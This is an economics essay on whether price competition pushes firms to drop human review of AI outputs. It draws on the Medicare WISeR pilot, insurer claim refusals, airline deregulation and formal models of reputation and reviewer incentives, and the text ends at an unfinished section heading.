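# Whether price competition strips human oversight out of AI deployment

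## What human oversight costs, and what deregulation changed

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means any arrangement that lets a person check, stop or correct what an AI system does, such as having a bank clerk approve each payment an AI proposes or giving an engineer the ability to shut a system down. Oversight costs money, mostly in wages, and slows work down. A firm without it can charge less than a rival that keeps it, so some people fear that price competition will strip human oversight out of commercial AI, even where the public would be better off keeping it. A similar fear arose in the late 1970s, when the United States began to let airlines, truckers and railroads compete on price. Those industries now have decades of records on what followed.

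In January 2026 Medicare, the US federal insurance program for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, began a pilot called WISeR in six states. It covers 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, including spinal injections for back pain (Tahir, 2026, *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*). A doctor who wants to be sure of payment for one of these services first asks a private company, which uses AI to assess the request. The AI may not refuse a request on its own, because CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal (*WISeR Model Payment Methodology*). The company earns a share of what its refusals save and pays the costs of processing requests, so without this rule it would have to decide whether the review was worth the clinician's wage.

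### The forms of oversight and their price

Many AI systems in use still rely heavily on people. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. The cost of human involvement depends on where in the process it occurs.

Approval before action is the most expensive form of oversight because nothing takes effect until a person agrees to it. In 2023, former executives of Cigna, a large American insurer, told the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica that refusing a claim the ordinary way, with a nurse screening it and a doctor reviewing it, could cost a few hundred dollars, which was more than the cost of paying a small claim.

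Approval also takes time. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets a target of three days for an answer, or two when delay could endanger the patient. EFF, a digital-rights group that sued for the pilot's records, found that companies missed the three-day target for many requests and left one unanswered for 83 days. The office of Senator Cantwell, a critic of the pilot, published hospital data from Washington state in which patients waited two to four times longer for the procedures. The clinicians account for only some unknown part of these delays, because Medicare had largely avoided advance approval before and one company went live with unfinished software.

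Firms can reduce the cost of oversight by sending only doubtful cases to a person. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records, looking for the cheapest way to meet a set reliability target by passing some cases to a clinician. Two systems were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a 76% target, the first needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the second 29.6%. The second therefore needed about a quarter less review, a difference that the accuracy scores do not show.

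Reviewing only a sample of outputs is cheaper still. If a check costs $2 and a firm checks one output in fifty, oversight adds an average of four cents per output and causes almost no delay, but mistakes outside the sample go uncaught. Choosing the sample well saves more. Ye and Lyu (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, directed checks to the tasks where they were most useful and matched the accuracy of checks spread evenly across tasks with up to 22.7% fewer human labels.

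In live monitoring, a person watches the system work and steps in when something looks wrong. The person is paid by the hour whether or not anything happens, and the system can keep working without waiting for approval. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites older research in which people became less vigilant over time, and warns that people who must approve every decision start rubber-stamping as the volume grows. Knowing the subject may not be enough to catch errors. In an experiment described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks.

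Appeals shift the work of finding mistakes to the people who suffer them. The firm pays to review only the cases that somebody contests, and that person has to wait for the result. One Cigna customer, himself a doctor, spent seven months getting a $350 blood test paid for. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, patients and doctors appealed only 11.5% of refusals by the private insurers that offer Medicare plans, and the insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals appealed.

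### When a firm keeps its reviewers

Take a firm that is deciding whether to pay someone to check each output of an AI system. Let *e* be the share of outputs that contain an error, *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, *L* the loss that an uncaught error causes the firm, and *c* the cost of one review. A firm that looks only at its own costs keeps the reviewer when

*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

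The left side is the loss that an average review prevents. Suppose the AI errs 2% of the time, the reviewer catches 60% of errors, and a review costs $2, which buys two minutes from someone who costs $60 an hour. If each error costs the firm $100, a review prevents 0.02 × 0.6 × $100 = $1.20 of loss, so the firm saves 80 cents per output by stopping reviews. But if each error costs the firm and everyone else affected a total of $500, a review prevents $6 of loss for $2 and should stay. Erosion here means a firm dropping a safeguard that is worth more than it costs because other people bear most of the harm.

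Now let the AI improve until it errs only 0.5% of the time.

| AI error rate | Whose loss | Loss per error | Loss prevented per review | Worth $2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | The firm's | $100 | $1.20 | No |
| 2% | Everyone's | $500 | $6.00 | Yes |
| 0.5% | The firm's | $100 | $0.30 | No |
| 0.5% | Everyone's | $500 | $1.50 | No |

At the lower error rate, review costs more than it saves even when everyone's losses are counted, so dropping it is efficient. Dividing *c* by *d* × *L* gives the error rate below which review costs more than it saves, which is about 3.3% for the firm and 0.67% for everyone. As the AI improves, the firm will dismiss its reviewers too early, at 3.3%, and the public will bear a loss until the error rate falls below 0.67%. To tell whether a company caused harm when it stopped checking its AI's work, one therefore has to know how often the AI was wrong at the time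 and what its errors cost people outside the company.

For an insurer, *L* can even be negative. If it wrongly refuses a $350 test and the patient gives up, the insurer is $350 better off, so it has no financial reason to pay a doctor to catch the mistake. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal refusals from PXDX, a system that matched tests against a list of approved diagnoses. Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce more than 17,800 extra refusals a year and save about $2.4 million. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". PXDX was a simple algorithm from before the current generation of AI, but the incentive does not depend on the software. Medicare's WISeR pilot tries to correct this incentive by withholding or reclaiming a company's payment when an appeal succeeds. It also cuts pay for low quality scores, but EFF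 learned from the released records that the cut is only 5–10%.

The catch rate *d* can collapse even when a company keeps its human reviewers. Many states require a doctor to review a health insurer's refusal on medical grounds. Cigna's doctors signed these refusals, but they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 over two months, or roughly 100 hours in all. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about AI, because a reviewer who reads an AI's summary of the file may already have the AI's answer in mind. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a shallow review is a rational response when the consequences of a missed defect seem remote.

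A firm also doesn't automatically know *e*. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) works through a case in which a checker takes five minutes on average to find a mistake that is there, a caught mistake takes ten minutes to repair, and a missed one takes up ten hours. Checking is then worthwhile only while more than about 0.85% of drafts contain a mistake. To be 95% confident that the AI's rate is below that, the firm must check 352 drafts and find no mistakes. Few benchmarks can replace this test, because the firm needs to know the rate on its own work. A firm that stops checking altogether also can't notice if the rate rises again, which is a good reason to keep reviewing a sample.

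The cost *c* is highest where the AI does the most analysis. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of policing, argues that verifying an AI's analysis can mean repeating the work the AI was meant to take over.

 

The saving from dropping review is therefore large. Lijo calculates that on GDPval, a set of professional tasks compiled by OpenAI, the speedup from GPT-5, a 2025 model, is at most 3.6 times, however fast the model runs, because an expert needs time to review each output. A firm that skips the review avoids this limit and can pass some of the saving on to customers.

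The break-even condition does not depend on rivals, so a monopolist with the same numbers would drop the reviewer too. Competition matters because a firm with comfortable profits can afford to keep a reviewer who does not pay for himself, out of caution or habit, while a firm in a price war may not be able to. Competition can also favor keeping the reviewer by raising *L*, if customers who hear of errors can switch to a rival. The arithmetic does not determine which effect is stronger.

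### Why airlines are the comparison

Before 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board handled the economic regulation of American airlines, controlling their fares, their routes and which companies could enter the market. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulated their safety. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 lifted the economic controls but left the FAA's safety powers in place.

Airline deregulation is close to an ideal test of whether price competition erodes safeguards. It introduced price competition to an industry where safeguards such as maintenance and crew training were expensive and passengers could not easily inspect them, while the safety regulator stayed in place. But other things changed too. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991), a review of the research, notes, for instance, that air traffic controllers went on strike in 1981 and that small commuter airlines took over many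 routes from the jets.

Airline accident rates kept falling after deregulation, though there were good reasons to expect safety to suffer. Savage (2003) explains in *Deregulation and Safety* that a firm chooses its price and its level of safety together, so a change that forces one down may well affect the other. While the government fixed fares, airlines competed through frequent flights, new aircraft and in-flight comforts. Once they could compete on fares, they cut back on the comforts, and it would have been no surprise if safety had declined too.

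Even if safety had declined after deregulation, that would not necessarily have been a bad outcome, because, as Savage points out, nobody had shown that the earlier level was the right one. Airlines that could not compete on price may have provided too much quality. Likewise, some of the human review that competition removes from AI deployment may not have been worth its cost. Savage also observes that economic rules had sometimes protected safety as a side effect. In trucking, limits on entry had kept out some unsafe operators, and after deregulation Congress had to pass explicit safety laws to do the same.

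Two differences between AI and aviation weaken the comparison. No AI regulator has authority like the FAA's over the safety of every commercial operator. Medicare's clinician rule applies only to the companies in one pilot program, and a firm using similar software for another purpose may face no such requirement. AI also changes faster. A system's error rate can halve from one model to the next, so a review that was worth its cost in January may not be by December, and a rule that fixes the amount of review can go out of date just as quickly.

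Harm from AI is also harder to count. Economists could study the effects of deregulation only because investigators examine airline accidents and publish their findings. A wrongful refusal of treatment usually comes to light only if somebody appeals, and even appeals can go unrecorded. KFF notes that the data for traditional Medicare contain no information on appeals for 2023 or 2024.

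## The case that price competition removes human review

If researchers struggle to count an AI system's errors, its customers usually can't count them either. The fear that price competition will remove human review starts from this problem, but it rests on several separate arguments. Some of them would apply equally to a monopolist, and where those hold, limiting competition would not restore human review.

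### Customers who cannot see the review

The reviewer from the earlier example costs $2 per output and catches 60% of the errors of an AI that errs 2% of the time. If each uncaught error costs the customer $300, review is worth $3.60 per output to the customer, who would pay $2 extra for it. But the customer can't see whether the review happens. If only half of the firms that advertise human review do any, the promise is worth just $1.80. An honest firm that charges $1.80 loses 20 cents on every output, while a dishonest one keeps the full $1.80. As honest firms give up, the promise becomes worth even less. The economist George Akerlof described this kind of spiral in 1970, using the market for used cars.

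Customers are slow to learn from experience whether a firm reviews its AI's work. If the AI makes errors in 2% of its outputs, a customer who buys 100 unreviewed outputs has a 13% chance of getting no errors. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, that chance rises to 61%, so a firm can pretend to check the work for longer as the AI improves.

If customers take a year to notice that a firm is skipping human review, a firm that sells a million outputs a year can collect $1.8 million for reviews it never did, then close. A firm that means to stay in business would be risking its future profits, and in economists' models of reputation that risk gives it a reason to keep reviewing.

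A monopolist also can't charge for review that buyers can't see, and it would save the same $2 by skipping it. Competition adds easy entry, which lets in firms that don't plan to stay. Their low prices reduce the margin from which an honest firm might have paid its reviewers anyway. The argument is weakest where the buyer is large enough to inspect the seller. Medicare, for example, requires a clinician's involvement in its WISeR pilot and scores the companies' work, but a patient whose request one of those companies refuses has no such power.

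### Firms with little to lose

A company can't lose more than it owns. A company with $10 million in assets might use an AI that has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 million disaster. If human review cost $300,000 a year and cut that chance to 0.2%, it would prevent an average of $800,000 of harm a year. But the company would be bankrupt after the first $10 million, so its own expected loss would fall by only $80,000 a year. It would come out $220,000 a year ahead by dismissing the reviewers. Review would pay for itself only if the company had at least $37.5 million to lose.

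The incentive to remove human review gets stronger as bankruptcy approaches. In papers from the late 1970s and the 1980s, the economists Jeremy Bulow and John Shoven, and later Devra Golbe, studied why the shareholders of a failing firm may welcome extra risk. They keep the gains if the gamble works, while lenders and victims bear most of the loss if it fails. A firm that will run out of cash in six months can cut its reviewers and use the money saved on wages to stay open a little longer, and if it fails anyway, a disaster costs its shareholders almost nothing more.

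Price competition matters here because it can drain a firm's profits and reserves, but heavy debts or a recession can do the same. A monopolist with depleted reserves would have the same reason to gamble. A rich firm would lack that reason even in a competitive market. The argument also assumes that nobody charges the firm for the risk in advance. An insurer that covered the full $100 million and based its premium on the quality of the human review would restore the firm's incentive to keep it.

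Most firms can easily pay for ordinary mistakes that cost $100 each. But firms that use AI may be more likely to face losses they can't pay, because one system can repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases before anyone notices.

### Paying a reviewer to find rare errors

So far the cost of a review has stayed fixed at $2. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that a careful review gets more expensive as AI improves. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business journal, the reviewer spends effort on outputs that are almost always correct, so keeping that person attentive takes more and more money. Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

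*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) sets out a general version of the model. An employer hands a reviewer the AI's output. The reviewer can read it carefully, which takes effort, or approve it at a glance. The employer can't observe the effort, only whether the final output is correct, so it ties the reviewer's pay to correctness. The reviewer then weighs the effort of careful reading against the extra pay it is likely to bring.

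Suppose careful reading takes effort the reviewer values at 60 cents and catches 60% of errors. If the AI errs 2% of the time, 98% of outputs are correct when the reviewer only glances at them and 99.2% when the reviewer reads them carefully. Careful reading raises the reviewer's chance of being paid by 1.2 percentage points, so the employer has to pay $50 for each correct output to make it worth the effort.

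| AI error rate | Correct after a glance | Correct after careful reading | Pay needed per correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 99.2% | $50 |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 99.8% | $200 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.96% | $1,000 |

Nearly all of this money rewards the reviewer for outputs the AI got right. Yin and colleagues prove that when pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs, the pay must grow at least in proportion to one divided by the error rate. They treat Bastani and Cachon's results as a special case.

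No employer would pay $1,000 for a check like this. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a firm may instead put off using advanced AI, let the AI work alone and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. The last option resembles a result from an older model in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020), where an organization that wants its staff to make an effort is likely to invest less in the AI's reliability.

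The paradox can arise without competition. Yin and colleagues model one employer and its workers, with no rival firms, so a monopolist would face the same cost. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) likewise models a single worker, who decides how much to hand to an AI and how carefully to check it by weighing success against cost. Competition probably matters more for how the firm responds. A firm in a price war can't easily delay adopting an AI that its rivals already use, or deliberately choose a worse one, so letting the AI work alone may be the only one of the three responses it can afford.

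The figures in the table depend on how the employer pays. It could use a more complex scheme, such as a large bonus for a month of nearly perfect work. Yin and colleagues show that the cost of any scheme based only on accuracy still grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero, but the lower bound they prove for that cost grows much more slowly than the figures in the table. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, the bound rises by about 77% as the error rate falls from 2% to 0.1%, while the cost in the table rises twentyfold.

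The employer could also pay only for errors that the reviewer catches. The bonus would still have to rise from $50 at the 2% error rate to $1,000 at 0.1%, but the employer would pay it less often, so the average cost would stay at 60 cents per output. At the lower error rate, however, the reviewer would go about 1,700 outputs between bonuses, and few people would accept such a job.

Yin and colleagues propose that the employer deliberately make the AI fail on a small share of tasks to which the employer already knows the answers, and pay the reviewer a bonus for each planted error they correct. Someone has to prepare these tasks, but if 2% of outputs contain planted errors, a $50 bonus is enough to keep our reviewer reading carefully, and it no longer has to grow as the AI improves.

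Another assumption is that the reviewer can't tell where the errors are likely to be. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when the AI made a confident prediction. The best policy they identified was to automate the confident cases and leave the uncertain ones to people. Suppose an AI makes errors in 0.5% of its outputs, and can flag a tenth of its outputs that contain 80% of those errors. A reviewer who reads only the flagged outputs will see errors in 4% of them, a higher rate than the AI had before it improved. Employers can also observe some effort directly, for instance by recording how long a doctor spends on a file.

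*Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It assumes that AI makes passable work much easier but careful work only a little easier. Suppose careful work takes $10 of effort and always succeeds, while careless work takes $6 and succeeds 80% of the time. A firm that pays only for success has to offer $20 for careful work, because care takes $4 more effort and raises the chance of being paid by 20 percentage points. If AI cuts the two efforts to $8 and $2, the gap grows to $6, and the firm has to offer $30 for careful work even though that work has become easier.

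If each success is worth $100 to the firm, it earned $80 from a careful worker before the AI arrived and would earn $70 now. A worker with no better offer elsewhere will do careless work for $2, which leaves the firm $78 on average. The firm therefore stops asking for care, even though it earns $2 less than it did before the AI.

Fahn and colleagues say the jobs at risk are those that depend on judgment, verification and responsibility for quality. They attribute the result to competition in the labor market rather than between sellers. When workers have good alternatives, the firm must pay them well anyway and may as well ask for careful work in return. The result also depends on AI helping careless workers more than careful ones. A tool that made errors easier to spot could have the opposite effect.

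### Cheap output and scarce checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the argument from one reviewer to the whole economy. In their theory, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. But the cost of verifying the result falls much less, because people can read and think only so fast and may have to wait a long time to learn whether a decision was right.

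The verifiable share is the share of AI work that people can afford to check. Imagine a company whose lawyers have time to check 1,000 contracts a month. If its AI drafts 2,000, the verifiable share is 50%. If drafting becomes so cheap that the company produces 20,000, the share falls to 5%, although the lawyers are working as hard as before. To keep up, the company would have to hire many more lawyers, and if other companies did the same, lawyers' wages would rise.

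Catalini and colleagues argue that the first popular AI products made things people could check in seconds, such as chat replies, images and short pieces of code. As AI systems take on longer tasks, more of their work becomes cheap to produce but too expensive to verify. They call this the "Runaway Risk Zone". A firm there can leave the output unused or use it unchecked. Using it unchecked is rational for the firm if it keeps the gains while other people bear most of the harm from hidden errors.

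Even a monopolist would have an incentive to erode human review if it could push the harm from unchecked output onto others. Competition adds pressure because a firm that won't sell unchecked output will have higher costs than a rival that does. Catalini and colleagues expect the pressure to deploy AI to continue even where verification is hard.

Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of reviewers to shrink. People become experts partly by doing routine work, such as drafting contracts as a junior lawyer. If AI takes over the drafting, firms hire fewer juniors, and some years later fewer people can check the AI. They call this the "Missing Junior Loop". Meanwhile, senior experts record their judgments as data, which firms use to train the systems that replace them.

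Competition contributes more clearly to the loss of junior jobs, though this is mainly competition for workers. A firm that pays to train a junior may lose that person to a rival that trained nobody, so each firm would rather let others do the training. A monopolist that expected to need reviewers in ten years would have more reason to train its own.

Experienced reviewers can lose their skills too. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models people who learn from cases in which the AI fails and lose skill when they leave cases to it. As failures become rarer, people have to handle a larger share of cases themselves to stay in practice. The paper estimates that radiologists, whose AI is already good, would have to read more than nine in ten cases without decisive help from it. A hospital that did this would give up most of the savings from automation, and a cheaper rival could take its business.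 The required share would be lower if checking correct outputs also kept people in practice, but it would still rise as the AI improved unless people learned as much from correct outputs as from failures.

Much of Catalini and colleagues' argument depends on whether verification remains tied to human time. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon recommends anything that makes inspection faster or easier, which could include AI tools that help people audit other AI. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks and create false confidence. If developers can build checkers that fail in different ways from the systems they check, the cost of verification could fall along with the cost of automation, and unchecked work would no longer have to pile up.

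The argument also depends on unchecked work remaining risky. A fall in the share of work that people can verify is evidence of harm only if the errors in the unchecked part cost more than finding them would.

### More rivals, more automation

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) makes the argument that depends most directly on the number of competitors, though it is about jobs and consumer demand rather than oversight. In its model, workers who lose their jobs to AI spend less, which reduces sales across the industry. The firm that replaced them keeps all the savings on wages but bears only its own share of the lost sales.

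Let *s* be the saving from automating one task, *ℓ* the spending that the industry loses as a result, *N* the number of identical firms, and *k* a measure of how quickly automation gets harder as a firm does more of it. Each firm automates a share of its tasks equal to (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*. The firms' combined profit would be highest if they all stopped at (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. The excess is

*ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*.

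These formulas apply when both shares lie between zero and one. The excess is zero for a monopolist and grows with each additional firm.

In an example from Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, AI does a task for 30% of a worker's wage, so the saving, *s*, is 70% of the wage, and each lost job costs the industry sales worth 35% of the wage. If *k* equals the wage, the firms would do best collectively by automating 35% of tasks, as a monopolist would. Two competing firms would each automate 52.5%, seven would each automate 65%, and a very large number would each approach 70%, twice the level that is best for them collectively. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore expect the most excessive automation in fragmented industries that use the most capable AI.

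The basic model covers one industry in a single period, with identical firms and fixed wages. It assumes that workers spend more of their income on the industry's products than owners do, and that displaced workers don't recover all their lost pay. If displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, competing firms would automate too little rather than too much. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also examine falling wages, free entry of new firms and spending by owners, and find that firms usually still automate too much. They acknowledge that layoffs had not yet reached the scale at which the effect would be easy to detect.

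The model can't show that competition removes too much human review, because it assumes that AI and people produce work of the same quality. If a firm lays off a reviewer, the model includes the reviewer's lost spending but not the errors that nobody catches.

A similar argument about oversight would work only if one firm's errors hurt its rivals. A scandal at one firm might, for example, make customers distrust every firm that uses AI. With ten equal firms, the one that caused the scandal would then bear only a tenth of the lost business, so it would spend too little on review. But if customers switched to its rivals instead, that firm would bear the whole loss, and competition would give it a reason to keep its reviewers.

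## The case that market forces protect human review

Some economists argue that markets can protect quality because a dishonest firm risks losing future profits. They have worked out how large those profits must be for honesty to pay.

### What a good name is worth

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) models a market where no court enforces promises and managers place no value on honesty. Customers can't judge quality before they buy, but they tell one another afterward, so a firm that cheats once loses all of them. A firm in this market stays honest only while the future profits it would forfeit are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. If competition has pushed the price down to cost, firms will cheat, because they earn no profit from honest work and so lose nothing when their customers leave.

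Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, turned this condition into a price. Let *C* be the cost of a careful product, *C*₀ the cost of the worst product that the firm could sell in its place, and *r* the interest rate over the time that customers take to notice. The price must be at least

*C* + *r* × (*C* − *C*₀).

Suppose an AI output costs $5 to produce without human review and $7 with it, customers take a year to notice that review has stopped, and interest is 10% a year. The price must then be at least $7.20 for honest review to be as profitable as secretly dropping it. At that price, an honest firm earns 20 cents per output every year, which is worth $2.20 today, counting this year's profit. A dishonest firm sells a $5 product for $7.20 and gains the same $2.20, but only until customers notice. At any lower price, cheating pays better. The profit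 margin therefore helps protect review, and it has to be larger when customers are slower to notice cheating.

| When customers learn that review has stopped | Profit needed per output |
|---|---|
| After one year | $0.20 |
| After five years | $1.22 |
| With a 10% chance each year | $2.00 |

Shapiro mentions safety features as something customers may struggle to judge even after they buy. Customers may have the same trouble with the rare errors of a good AI, so the profit margin needed to keep a firm honest probably grows as its AI improves.

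Customers may not be willing to pay that much. In the last row, reviewed outputs would cost $9 and unreviewed ones $5. The customer from the earlier example, who valued review at $3.60, would buy the unreviewed output, even though review costs only $2 to provide. *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro, 1982) concluded more generally that reputation protects quality imperfectly because it rewards good work only after a delay.

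Customers who understand the industry's costs can protect the margin from price competition. If a rival cuts its price to $7.10 and our firm has to match it, honesty is worth $1.10 per output and cheating $2.10. These customers would see that a firm charging $7.10 has a reason to cheat, and would refuse to buy from it. Allen (1984), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, showed that this refusal can stop firms from cutting prices. But customers would have to know what careful work costs, which is a lot to expect. Klein and Leffler accept that customers are usually unsure, and suggest that firms therefore spend conspicuously on things they could never resell, such as advertising, to show that they have something to lose.

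New firms don't necessarily eliminate the margin either. In Shapiro's model, a new firm has to charge the low-quality price until it has proved itself. In our example, it would lose $2 per output in its first year and then earn 20 cents a year, and those later earnings are worth exactly $2. The margin only repays what the firm spent on building its reputation, so it doesn't attract many competitors.

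The protection fails when a firm doesn't expect to collect those later profits, as with the failing and short-lived firms described earlier. It is also weaker for firms with few assets tied to the business. Klein and Leffler point out that a machine the firm can't easily resell works like collateral, because the firm loses part of the machine's value if customers leave. A start-up that rents both its AI model and its computers has little such collateral.

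Legal minimums can help reputation deter cheating. If the law required every firm to do a spot check costing 50 cents per output, a firm that cheated could save only $1.50 by dropping the rest of the review. The margin needed would fall from 20 cents to 15 in the first row of the table, and from $2 to $1.50 in the last. Shapiro finds that a minimum standard benefits buyers who want high quality in this way, but harms those who would have preferred a cheaper, lower-quality product.

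### Rivals that compete on safety

Reputation gives a firm a reason not to become careless, and competition might also make firms safer than they would otherwise be. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI developer that supplies several competing deployers, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. The chatbot lowers an agency's costs but sometimes gives bad advice, which results in fines or lost goodwill for the agency. The developer first chooses how much to spend on safety training. The agencies then bargain with it over fees, decide whether to pay for more training of their own, and compete for customers.

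An agency's cost per sale is

*a* + *b*/*n*^*β*,

where *n* is the amount of safety training behind its chatbot, *a* the cost that would remain with perfect training, *b* the size of the accident costs that training can reduce, and *β* how quickly it reduces them. Suppose *a* is $5, *b* is $4, *β* is 0.5, and *n* counts thousands of training examples. With 4,000 examples a sale costs $7, with 16,000 it costs $6, and with 64,000 it costs $5.50.

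An agency with lower costs can win customers from its rivals. Each agency will pay for this advantage, although the agencies would not if they acted together, because the group gains nothing when a customer moves from one to another. Competing deployers therefore invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's combined profit. In the model of layoffs described earlier, firms also ignored the losses they caused their rivals, but the result was too much automation.

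However, investing more than the industry would like is a weak standard, and adding competitors can still reduce safety. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to deployers whose products are halfway between unrelated and identical, with *β* still at 0.5 and deployers paying for the final part of training themselves.

| Competing deployers | Safety training behind each product, compared with a market of two | Compared with the level that maximizes industry profit |
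|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 121% |
| 5 | 78% | 176% |
| 10 | 58% | 252% |

With more rivals, each deployer invests less in training because it has fewer sales over which to spread the cost. The decline reverses only if there are so many deployers that the developer does all the training itself. One training program can benefit all of them, so the developer has more reason to invest as their number grows.

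The developer may still invest too little, because it can't collect the full value of its work. Suppose better training would cost $3 million and save five deployers $1 million each. If the developer could recover only half of those savings through higher fees, it would turn the program down. The deployers would gain by jointly paying for it, but each negotiates its fee alone. Free models that anyone can download may make this worse. Tsoy finds that when deployers use one, total safety investment is generally lower, because no developer is adding safety training in order to charge more.

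These results depend on who pays for accidents. In the basic model the deployers pay, and the comparison with industry profit leaves out harm to anyone else, which an appendix adds. Suppose that five deployers bear only $100 of every $500 in losses, as in our earlier example, and that perfect training would eliminate the rest. Tsoy's formulas then imply that they invest about 37% of what would be best for everyone, but still 76% more than would be best for the industry. Erosion can therefore occur even when firms compete hard on safety.

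Moving liability to the developer doesn't necessarily help. If the law splits existing liability between the developer and deployers, the developer raises its fees to cover its share and investment stays the same. New liability for harm that nobody currently pays for does raise investment if training can prevent most of that harm.

Tsoy's formula describes frequent, small errors that decline smoothly with more training, and it leaves out catastrophic risks. Competition to cut costs would do little to prevent a disaster too large for the deployer to pay for, because the deployer's losses are limited, as described earlier. Tsoy also assumes that AI doesn't let one firm drive the others out of the market, though this may not hold for long in industries where AI is advancing quickly.

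The model supports the claim that market forces favor safer AI more clearly than the claim that they protect human review. A deployer pays for safety training once, and the training lowers the cost of every later sale. Review costs $2 per output, and it prevents less loss as training makes errors rarer.

### What crashes cost airlines

Both arguments require accidents to be expensive for the company that causes them. Fatal airline crashes are a good test, because they are widely reported and investors can react the next day. According to Rose, the economists Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman studied 62 fatal accidents with passengers on board between 1962 and 1985. The airline's shares fell by an average of 1.3% on the first trading day and 1.5% over two days, a loss of about $12 million in 1990 dollars.

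Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney compared 34 crashes that involved pilot error with 22 in which the airline was not at fault. After crashes involving pilot error, the airline's shares fell 1.6% in one day and 2.3% in two days, a loss of $22 million to $31 million. The fall was about half as large when the airline was not at fault, but Rose notes that the estimates are too imprecise to show that investors reacted differently to the two groups.

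Insurers also charged airlines more after at-fault crashes. Mitchell and Maloney estimated that an airline's extra liability premiums over the next five years added up to about 90% of its annual premium before the crash. The increases in all insurance costs totaled about $10 million, a third to a half of the fall in share value.

These penalties are small for a disaster. Suppose a safeguard lowers the yearly chance of a fatal crash by one percentage point, which would be a very large effect. If a crash costs shareholders $31 million, that reduction is worth $310,000 a year to them. If the safeguard cost $1 million a year, the market's reaction would not be enough to make the airline keep it. Airlines usually insure their aircraft and their liability to victims, so most of the direct cost of a crash falls on the insurer.

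Passengers seem to have reacted to crashes only after deregulation. Borenstein and Zimmerman found that crashes had almost no effect on demand between 1960 and 1977. For 13 accidents from 1978 to 1985, they estimated that the airline lost the equivalent of 10–15% of one month's traffic, mostly within two months. This is consistent with competition protecting safety by letting customers switch airlines. But the estimate is barely statistically significant, and it implies an average revenue loss of over $100 million, far more than the drop in the value of the airlines' shares.

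It is also unclear whether the passengers switched to other airlines. Rose reports that rivals' bookings did not clearly rise. Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* cites a study of Taiwan from 1981 to 1999 in which an airline that had a crash lost about 22% of its monthly demand for two and a half months, while demand for its rivals fell by 5%. If a crash makes people afraid to fly at all, careful airlines lose business too, and the careless one is at less of a disadvantage.

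The largest reaction in Rose's review involved an aircraft maker, McDonnell Douglas. After one of its DC-10s crashed in Chicago in 1979, the company lost about 10% of its market value in four days, and another 10% when the FAA grounded every DC-10. Ten years later another DC-10 crashed in Sioux City, but the FAA did not ground the fleet and the company's shares moved with the market. A third of passengers on the routes studied avoided the DC-10 for two weeks, but the plane's share of bookings had almost recovered within eight weeks. Rose therefore suspects that investors in 1979 were responding to the regulator as much as to any loss of reputation.

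However, small penalties don't prove that reputation is weak. Passengers know that flying carries some risk, so one crash may tell them little about an airline. Rose points out that a market could react mildly to ordinary crashes yet punish real carelessness so severely that no airline risks it. The share-price studies can't distinguish that market from one in which passengers don't notice.

Savage looks instead at how airlines compete. In theory, two airlines should both earn more if one offers greater safety at a higher fare, because they would then compete less directly on price. But the main airlines of a region have statistically indistinguishable safety records and hardly ever mention safety in their advertising. Savage's main explanation is that passengers can recognize a notoriously dangerous airline but can't rank the others, because crashes are too rare, and their causes often too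 strange, to show which airlines are more careful.

An airline that spends more on safety than its rivals can't charge extra for it, and one that spends a little less can keep charging the normal fare, possibly for years, until its accident rate reveals the difference. Airlines still keep some precautions, because any precaution that costs less than the crash losses it prevents saves them money, whether or not passengers notice. Beyond those precautions, fear of notoriety deters only cuts large enough to make an airline stand out. Similarly, fear of scandal might deter an insurer from dismissing all the doctors who review its AI's refusals, but few patients would notice if it halved the time each doctor spent reviewing them.

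### Whether AI buyers, courts and insurers can do better

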